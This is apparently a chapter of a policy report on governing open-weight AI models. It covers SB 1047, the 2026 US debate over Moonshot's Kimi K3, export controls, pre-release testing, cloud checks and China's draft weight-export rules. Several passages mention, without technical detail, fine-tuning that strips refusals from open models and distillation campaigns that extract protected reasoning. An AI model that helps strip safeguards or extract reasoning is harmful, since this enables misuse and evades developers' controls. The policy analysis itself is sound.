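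SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm before releasing a model above the threshold. Critical harm included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The duty would have extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and versions fine-tuned by others. Responsibility would have passed to the modifier only if it had spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just under a third of 10^26 and close to the proportion the Commission later chose. For smaller modifications, SB 1047 explicitly left responsibility with the original developer, whereas the EU leaves some of it unassigned.

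It makes sense to hold the original developer responsible because it has the money and expertise to test a model properly, and it decides whether to release the weights, which nobody can reverse. A student who removes a model's refusals could never pay for the damage from a major cyberattack, and victims may be unable to find an anonymous modifier. The prospect of a lawsuit would also give every large developer a reason to run tests like OpenAI's, even if it would prefer not to know the results.

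Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that no developer can predict every use of its model, and that the bill would harm open-source development and academic research. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, wanted lawmakers to regulate applications rather than general-purpose models. He compared such a model to an electric motor, which can power a blender or a guided bomb. The comparison works well for the recruitment assistant, where the risk comes from how the model is used. It fits less well when the model already has the dangerous capability and the modifier only removes the refusals.

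Li's objection about prediction is also weaker than it seems, because reasonable care would not have required a developer to foresee each modified version. Everyone in the field knows that people will remove refusals, and a developer could have tested for that. Her worry about open models is more convincing, because no known safeguard reliably survives determined fine-tuning. If tests showed that an altered model could enable critical harm, the developer's only lawful options might have been to remove the capability or keep the weights closed. Supporters could reply that this was the purpose of the bill.

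The bill would have had little immediate effect on open models. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well under half the bill's threshold. In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill concentrated on the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. His criticism was reasonable, but it applies just as well to SB 53, which he signed a year later with the same compute threshold and no duty of care for derivatives.

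## Kimi K3, and the American options of bans, sanctions, export controls and cloud checks

California's and New York's laws mainly cover what the largest developers disclose, and give neither state much power to keep a foreign model off American computers. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. American technology shares fell, and officials began to discuss what the federal government could do about a model that anyone can download.

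### The dispute in Washington

According to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), Axios reported on 20 July that K3 had revived earlier attempts by parts of the Trump administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models. Within days, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model and threatened sanctions. The industry letter of 24 July defending open weights was partly a response to these plans. Its signatories grew from 25 to more than 230. Google and OpenAI signed after first abstaining, but Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

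*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had imposed no general ban, and the Commerce Department had not blacklisted any developer over the copying allegations. The government acted on chips instead, with a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November and limits how much American computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. The next day, the Republican chairmen of two House committees called for a ban limited to government and sensitive infrastructure. On 3 December, three bills on chip exports passed the last committee step needed to join the annual defence bill, but they are not yet law, and none of these measures stops anyone from downloading K3.

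### A ban on use by American businesses

A general ban would make it illegal for an American company to run a Chinese open-weight model, whether on its own servers or through an inference host. Cursor and many other companies would have to change their products. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and DoorDash has deployed several Chinese model families, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, Chinese models have accounted for at least 30 per cent of enterprise use every week since February, according to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*.

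In Anthropic's July statement, Dario Amodei accepts that open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, because developers can hardly monitor or recall them. He still rejects a ban on business use, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Companies such as Airbnb would comply with a ban, but it would not stop a fraudster from using a model he had already downloaded, and it would not have affected CopyCop's operators or ChatBIT's developers.

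Recent attacks in South Korea support him. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which presents the attacks as a warning about Chinese models, cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A rule for American businesses would not have stopped the attacker from using either.

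A ban would also put Americans at a disadvantage. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary on the dispute, points out that the rest of the world would keep using the models while American researchers could not. Under a ban, Hugging Face, an American company, would have had to find another model to investigate the July intrusion.

The two chairmen have a better case for their narrower ban, because it is aimed less at criminals' use of Chinese models than at American institutions' dependence on them. They compare the models to Huawei equipment, which small carriers kept buying because it was cheap, until Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. They would prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for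 them. A water company that relies on a model with a hidden flaw is itself at risk, so it has a reason to obey the ban that a fraudster lacks.

Even a narrow ban would be hard to apply to fine-tuned models. The committee notes that a model can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed and built into other products without disclosure of its origin. A federal contractor might buy software from a firm that uses an inference host, which offers an American company's fine-tuned version of a Chinese model. The contractor would have to trace the model through each of these suppliers, and someone would have to decide whether the American company's changes had made it an American model. Better model cards, such as Chae and colleagues propose, would help more here than they could have against CopyCop, because most of these companies would fill them in honestly.

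### Sanctions over distillation

Sanctions would punish a developer for how it made its model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Chinese companies that illegally copy American AI could face sanctions or be added to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Companies on the list generally cannot buy advanced American technology, including Nvidia's best chips.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of building an internal system to distil American models on a large scale while hiding the activity. He also claimed that the company had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had further computing power in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House account, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*.

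Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning from its models, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

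Moonshot told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. An unnamed person familiar with the company later told Reuters that collecting training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become so difficult that Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can distil other models and still make most of its progress through better engineering.

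The public evidence does not establish how much K3's training relied on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's total covers several companies and counts suspected exchanges, and Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with Moonshot. Moonshot also had little time to use Fable 5. Anthropic had to disable it three days after its release in June, and K3 appeared in mid-July. Fable's outputs could have helped in the last stages of K3's training, but Moonshot can hardly have built a model of that size around them. Older Claude models had been available for much longer.

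It is also unclear which law distillation breaks. Anthropic's terms forbid it, but breaching a contract is not theft. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, calls questions about who owns the data in AI systems "fraught". American developers trained their models on text that other people wrote, so they have reason to be wary of a court defining theft broadly.

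Even well-founded sanctions would not affect the copies of K3 that people already have. Semafor's technology editor wrote in *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* that you "can't stop software at the border". Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, although it is on the Entity List. Sanctions might have more effect on large American customers. Some newer Chinese licences require such companies to negotiate a separate agreement with the developer, and they could not lawfully sign one with a company under Treasury sanctions. This would not affect a small firm that had downloaded the weights for free, because it would not need such an agreement.

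Technical defences seem to have done more so far. Anthropic now prevents users from altering a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning, and has separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones. One of Reuters' sources said such measures were partly responsible for the delay of GLM-5.5, Z.ai's next flagship model. If that is right, monitoring closed models may delay the release of better open ones, although it does not affect people who self-host GLM-5.3.

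### Export controls on models

American export rules cover technology and software as well as goods, but they generally exclude published material. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models, but excluded published weights, as Gomes describes. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives a practical reason for the exclusion, which is that nobody can contain the distribution of weights once they are public.

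The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 regulation removed the category, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even if enforced, a control on weights leaving the United States could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing K3.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers very differently, in an order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Commerce later authorised release to specific trusted partners.

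The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips to China, according to Just Security. Applying one to a hosted model raised a new problem, because the weights stayed on servers in the United States and only prompts and answers crossed the border. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog treats it as an open question whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

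The letter had an immediate effect, whatever the courts might decide, because Anthropic could switch the models off. OpenAI could not have recalled the published copies of gpt-oss in response to a similar letter. Export controls on access therefore most affect the models that already have filters, monitoring and account bans.

### Export controls on computing power

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of published weights but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For a Chinese open-weight model, the clearest chokepoint is before publication, because training a new flagship model takes large numbers of advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of those chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. BIS (2026),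 the Commerce bureau that issued the November rule, says the rule is meant to close that route.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows it will provide more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centres already above the limit must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and that Commerce will decide case by case.

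A rough calculation shows which work this would slow. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example of the Dutch recruitment assistant, 750 of them perform 3 × 10^17. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, they would need

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 386 days. The Dutch company's whole fine-tuning job, at 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, would take them 16 seconds. The limit is a serious obstacle to training the next K3 and no obstacle to fine-tuning the present one.

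Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents computing power and prefers overseas providers. According to Reuters' sources, the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas access, and Kimi K4 could be delayed until mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai and DeepSeek depend less on foreign data centres, and both have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

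If flagship releases become rarer, the lag between closed and open models could grow, and the safeguards on closed models would delay misuse for longer. But the forecasts come from unnamed people and assume a complete cut-off, which case-by-case licensing might not produce. Developers can also get more out of the chips they already have. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion.

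Amodei favours tight chip controls mainly to keep authoritarian governments from gaining the most powerful AI, and sees any reduction in misuse as an indirect benefit. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that miss their aims and cause serious unintended harm. Another article in Just Security takes the middle view that the controls may buy time but cannot contain a technology that spreads through open releases and fine-tuning communities on every continent, which is plainly correct for models that people have already downloaded.

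Congress may go further. Three bills are on their way into the defence package, including the AI Overwatch Act. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that this act, in its original form, would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences for chip exports to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the bills have changed little since. They cover chips and the machines that make them, but not published weights.

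### Mandatory testing before release

A government could also require developers to show what a model can do before they publish it. Anthropic proposes this for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, wherever they come from. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that the model might act against its users' intentions. The results would show whether open weights added to the risk.

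Federal review of models before release is currently voluntary, under an executive order described in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has tried to make it compulsory. His Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers of the most advanced models to register them and give the weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release. Developers that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.

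The fine suits closed models better, because Anthropic could stop it from accruing by withdrawing its model. An open-weight model arguably remains available for as long as anyone offers a copy, so its developer might owe $36.5 million a year with no way to end the breach. A careful American company would avoid that risk by submitting the model. A foreign developer with no American assets might ignore the bill. However, Moonshot is preparing to list in Hong Kong at a reported valuation of about $50 billion, and might not want to disclose an unpaid American fine in its prospectus.

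For an open model, the test would have to include versions that the testers had altered. The House committee's report estimates that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 takes a few thousand dollars of computing, so the original model's refusal rate would be a poor measure of the danger. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is an example of such a test, but it needed specialist data and a large budget, and a government agency would struggle to repeat it in 21 days.

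Warner's efforts have not got far. In September he planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety tests before release (Belmore, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, 2026), but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). He has since introduced another bill with two other Democrats (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). In the House, a bipartisan draft bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal safety standards for powerful models.

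*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold 56 Senate seats from January. Their win improves the prospects of a testing law, but most Senate bills need 60 votes, and President Trump could still veto it.

Opponents argue that American restrictions would give China an advantage. Amodei partly concedes this by calling for tests that include China, and he considers limited cooperation possible because a biological weapon would threaten China too. Warner told Reuters, in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, that he also wants to work with China, France, the United Arab Emirates and others. For open-weight models, Chinese agreement would matter more than American legislation, because Chinese developers publish many of the most capable ones and Beijing has begun to consider its own controls.

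Even without China, an American law could have some effect by forbidding American hosting sites and inference hosts to offer untested models. People would find K4 on a foreign site instead, but most American companies would probably wait for the tested version.

### How much hardware a model needs

After publication, a self-hosted model still needs a computer, and the largest models need more computing power than most people own. The size of a model's file depends on the number of parameters and on how many bits store each one. Developers often use 16 bits, but people who want to run a model on less hardware can compress each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, this gives

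2 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 10^12 bytes,

or 1 terabyte. An accelerator, the specialised chip that runs large models, often has 80 gigabytes of memory. Dividing 1,000 by 80 gives 12.5, so the model needs at least 13 accelerators, and in practice more, because the system also has to store the conversation it is working on. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop.

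| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits each | Minimum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | 18 accelerators |
| GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 375 gigabytes | 5 accelerators |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 gigabytes | 1 accelerator |
| ChatBIT | 13 billion | 6.5 gigabytes | A good laptop |
| Smallest Llama 3 | 8 billion | 4 gigabytes | An ordinary laptop |

Someone who wants to use K3 privately will therefore probably rent the hardware. At an assumed $3 an hour each, 18 accelerators would cost about $1,300 a day. A criminal group could afford that for a week, but it would need an account with a company that could ask who it was.

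### What cloud companies and hosts could check

Suppliers of computing power differ in how much they can learn about a customer.

| Supplier | What it could know about the customer | What it could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that rents out machines | Name, payment details, ownership | Number of chips, hours of use, amount of data moved |
| Inference host | Account and payment details | The model, the prompts and the answers |
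| Model-sharing site | An account, if it requires one | Which file someone downloaded |
| Shop that sells a laptop | A payment | Nothing |

An inference host could restore most of the controls that self-hosting removes. Truth on the Market argues that firms which provide access to models are often the best placed to act. This is true of hosts that are willing to act, but one that advertises its lack of safeguards would have to be legally required to. According to an article in Lawfare, some of the debate has been about making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A duty based on a model's nationality would not cover an uncensored version of Llama, an American model.

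A cloud company that only rents out machines normally cannot see which model a customer runs or what the customer asks it. If a customer keeps 18 accelerators running day and night, the company might guess that they are using a very large model, but a university or a film studio could need the same number for other work. Fine-tuning is even harder to notice, because a job like the Dutch company's would occupy one chip for an afternoon.

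The November rule already introduces some customer checks. A chip supplier is expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether companies in China or other restricted countries own or control them, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models on behalf of such companies. If a data centre doesn't provide this information, the supplier must presume that a prohibited use is planned.

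These checks establish who owns the customer but cover little of what the customer does. Their 750-chip threshold is also far above what self-hosting requires. A Chinese company could run K3 on eighteen rented accelerators in Singapore, about a fortieth of the threshold, without triggering the checks. A fraudster could do the same, and might pass the checks anyway as a Singaporean with valid papers.

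In January 2024, Commerce proposed a general rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The November 2026 rule does not impose that duty, since it works through licences for chips going to data centres abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require licences for remote access to advanced chips if it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House has passed the bill, but it had not become law by late November.

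### The cost to privacy

An identity check alone is a relatively small burden, since most cloud companies already take a name and a payment card. Asking for a passport, though, would create a store of documents that could attract thieves, and would discourage people with good reasons for anonymity, such as journalists working under a hostile government. Attackers could also get around the check by using a victim's stolen access key to reach a rented server, as they have already done to reach Claude.

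Reading customers' prompts would sacrifice far more privacy. A hospital that self-hosts a model on rented machines to protect patient records would lose that protection if the cloud provider inspected the traffic. An acceptable rule might require cloud companies to verify customers who rent enough hardware for the largest models, and to hand over records only under a court order. This would help investigators identify a customer after a crime, but would rarely prevent one.

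Checks on downloads would harm lawful users more. A different article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would require developers to identify everyone who wanted the weights, which would destroy the open access that makes such models useful, and would do little about misuse within the United States. Anyone who passed the check could also share the file with people who had not. Rented computing power is easier to supervise because customers need the provider each time they use it.

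A limit based on hardware would become somewhat less effective as small models improved. A limit of 18 accelerators would cover K3 but miss GLM-5.4, and lowering it to one would require checks on everyone who rented a single chip, including students. If small models keep catching up with the best AI within about a year, as Epoch AI found in 2025, a criminal who has to rent a cluster for a certain capability in 2026 could run a model with that capability at home in 2027.

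## China's draft export controls on model weights

Most American measures against an open-weight model like Kimi K3 act late or indirectly, because its developer is in Beijing. The Chinese government could stop a Chinese company from publishing such a model. In October 2026 it proposed rules that would give it some control over the publication of the largest models.

### Dependence on Chinese base models

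Fine-tuned models are now often built on Chinese base models. Alibaba's Qwen models are the starting point for roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In mid-2026, Chinese models processed about 61 per cent of all tokens on OpenRouter. Neither figure represents all use, since many derivatives are only repackaged copies and OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare different models.

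The most capable open-weight models of 2026, including GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, came from Chinese companies. American and European developers publish weights too, but a company that wants the strongest available base model will usually choose a Chinese one, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, such a company could keep using its current model but would have to find its next one elsewhere.

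### What the draft would prohibit and restrict

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which would add 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue. Since 2001, the catalogue has listed technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only with a licence (restricted). Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI technologies that would be prohibited and 17 that would be restricted.

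A company could not export a prohibited technology. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), these technologies include AI that generates malicious code and evades detection above set performance levels, and models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category. A restricted technology needs a licence. Under the existing procedure, described in a 2025 guide on Mondaq, a company applies to the provincial commerce department before signing a contract, passes a technical review, and gets the licence only after signing. This procedure fits open-weight releases badly because they have no buyer or contract.

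For frontier models, the restriction covers the weights, source code, architecture and methods for faster training or use. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three tests, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology.

| Test | Chinese models that meet it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP of training compute | None released by 20 October | Misses large models that train cheaply |
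| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max | A developer can choose a slightly smaller size |
| Among the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking | No ranking body named, and positions change |

The compute threshold is the same as California's. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of it. Many large Chinese models use only a small part of their network for any given piece of text, which keeps training cheap for their size. One of the four models above the size threshold, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters, but its name indicates that about 95 billion are active at a time. If only the active parameters count in the usual estimate of training compute, it would reach the threshold after

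10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14 tokens,

or 175 trillion, nearly twelve times as many as the smallest Llama 3 model in the earlier example. For now, the parameter test therefore matters much more.

ChinaTalk thought it reasonable to expect the next models from Z.ai and DeepSeek to exceed 2 trillion parameters. But Z.ai's November release, GLM-5.4, is built on a model with only 750 billion. If it matches much larger models, as the company claims, the size test would miss a model about as capable as those it covers.

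The ranking test could cover such a model. Its criteria include overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, so doing well in one area might be enough for a model to qualify.

### How the training-data condition fits in

Reports differ on whether the tests apply to every large model. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes the restriction as covering models that were trained on "important data" and also have either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Important data, a category below core data, is broadly defined as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. On this reading, a developer could publish a model of any size that was not trained on such data.

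Jincheng Tongda & Neal and ChinaTalk read the draft differently. The firm treats the training-data condition and the frontier tests as separate entries, either of which is enough to bring a model under the controls. The draft makes an exception for models whose training data contains no more than 0.1 per cent important data, if the developer meets further conditions, and another for important data that is lawfully public. The firm notes that neither exception exempts a model from the frontier tests. Its reading is better supported because the firm goes through the entries and their exceptions one by one. If it is right, a small model trained on important data could need a licence, and so could a very large one trained without any.

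### Open releases and hosted access

The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wants to publish a restricted model for the first time would get an automatic licence. In answers to the press, which IT Home published in full, the commerce ministry said this would basically allow export as soon as the company files.

It is uncertain how quickly automatic licences would be issued. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences for technology exports. For imports of goods, they usually take ten working days.

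Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology, including exports already under way on that date. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, authorises foreigners to use Chinese technology, or comes under foreign control. An open licence authorises people everywhere to use the weights, so a new open release above the thresholds probably has to be registered. The form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk. Registration gives the ministry information but is not itself an export licence.

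Foreign customers can use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website without an export licence, because they receive its answers and not the technology.

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft | Who controls its use |
|---|---|---|
| API, app or website | Outside the controls | Developer |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible | Developer |
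| Weights delivered to a foreign customer or inference host | Presumably an ordinary licence | Customer or host |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence | Anyone who downloads it |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls | Anyone who has them |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls, but not clearly defined | Mostly the user |

A developer that publishes weights has to file with the ministry and wait for an "automatic" answer, and it is unclear how long that will take. A developer that sells access through an API can launch without filing. The difference is small if the ministry answers the same day. If answers became slow or unpredictable, more developers would probably keep their best models behind an API. That would restore filters, monitoring and account bans, run by Chinese companies. API-only access would not suit a foreign hospital that self-hosts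 to protect patient records.

The draft favours hosted access most, open publication next, and private transfers of weights least. A developer that gave its weights to a single foreign cloud company would presumably need an ordinary licence, but it could publish them worldwide with an automatic one, and the cloud company could then download the public copy.

### Three releases under the draft

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot would need a licence if it were publishing the model for the first time. Because its weights are already public, the controls do not cover them, and people can keep downloading and fine-tuning them. The exclusion covers only what Moonshot has published, so unpublished training code and the weights of a new version would still need a licence.

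Suppose Moonshot then finishes a K4 with 3 trillion parameters. Until the final catalogue takes effect, the company would have to register the release, and after that it would also need an automatic licence. If the licence took ten working days, the release would slip by two weeks, about as long as Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for safety work. The delay would be much more serious if K4 were so good at hacking that officials treated it as prohibited malicious-code technology, because automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies. It is unclear whether the prohibition could cover a general model or only a system built for attacks.

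A model with 30 billion parameters would be far below the size threshold and almost certainly below the compute threshold, but it would still be restricted if it ranked among the world's top ten for training efficiency, for example. According to Akin, the relevant ranking is the one at the time of export. A model that nobody has used yet cannot rank highly for usage, so publishing the weights on the first day would avoid a restriction based on usage. If a developer first offered the model through an API to watch for misuse, the model might become popular enough for its weights to be restricted. The rule would slightly discourage the staged releases that the UK AI Security Institute recommends.

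The uncertainty also extends to software. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, which makes models run faster. Colville thinks it arguably needed a licence, because it supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then the most-used model on OpenRouter. But nobody outside the ministries knows whether officials would rely on OpenRouter's ranking.

### Misuse, strategic assets or paperwork

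The commerce ministry presents the controls mainly as protection against misuse, warning that non-state actors could use AI-generated malicious code against infrastructure, defence and government systems. The concern has some basis, since CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The ban on malicious-code technology fits this explanation well. The frontier tests fit it less well, because a model can be popular or cheap to train without being dangerous. Automatic licensing for open releases fits it worst, since nobody can monitor or recall a model once its weights are public.

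The aim of protecting commercial and strategic interests explains more of the list. HK01 (2026), a Hong Kong news site, carried a commentary describing the technologies as strategic assets that give China bargaining power. ChinaTalk sees the entries on frontier models and chip design as mainly protecting intellectual property. It links the registration of foreign takeovers to Manus, a start-up founded in China that Meta agreed to buy in December 2025, a deal Chinese authorities later had reversed. But the draft also offers an automatic licence to publish model designs, which a government determined to keep them from competitors would be unlikely to do.

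The controls could also turn out to be mostly a formality. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Global Times, calls the revision routine and stresses its support for open source. Colville expects open releases to continue and thinks the priority is monitoring, but he says officials could later use the licences to delay or block releases.

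Officials had discussed stricter limits. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a Reuters report from early July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. Nine days after the report, President Xi Jinping publicly called for encouraging open source. For open-weight models, the October draft looks like a compromise between these positions. It lets releases continue but gives the government a record of them and a procedure it could tighten without a new law.

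### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue since, so the registration duty remains in force and the proposed licences do not yet apply. On 20 November, Akin wrote that the scope of both the controls and the registration duty was still unsettled.

Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the draft influenced these decisions. Alibaba can earn more from a model that customers can use only through its own service, and a summer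 of AI-related attacks had given all three companies other reasons to worry about hacking.

If Alibaba continues to withhold its flagship models, that could affect fine-tuners more than anything the draft requires, because so many of them build on Qwen. The effect of the reduced hacking abilities is harder to assess. If the companies only trained their models to refuse more requests, people who modify the models could easily undo the change.

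### Weights already downloaded

The draft covers transfers from China, so it does not affect copies that people already have. For example, it does not require a company in India or Germany to stop using a Qwen model on its own servers. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) makes the same point about existing deployments. Foreign hosting sites can keep offering the public files, and modifiers can keep building on them.

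A restriction on future releases would have a gradual effect. Existing models would keep all their abilities but fall further behind new closed ones, so the safeguards on closed models would delay misuse for longer. Much of the burden would fall on lawful users, because a company that fine-tunes an ageing base has to accept a weaker product, pay for a closed model or find another supplier. Another supplier could be the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia formed in March 2026 with Mistral AI and others to build open frontier models. If the coalition succeeded, attackers could download its models too, and China's controls would have had less effect on what people can do with open models than on where those models come from.
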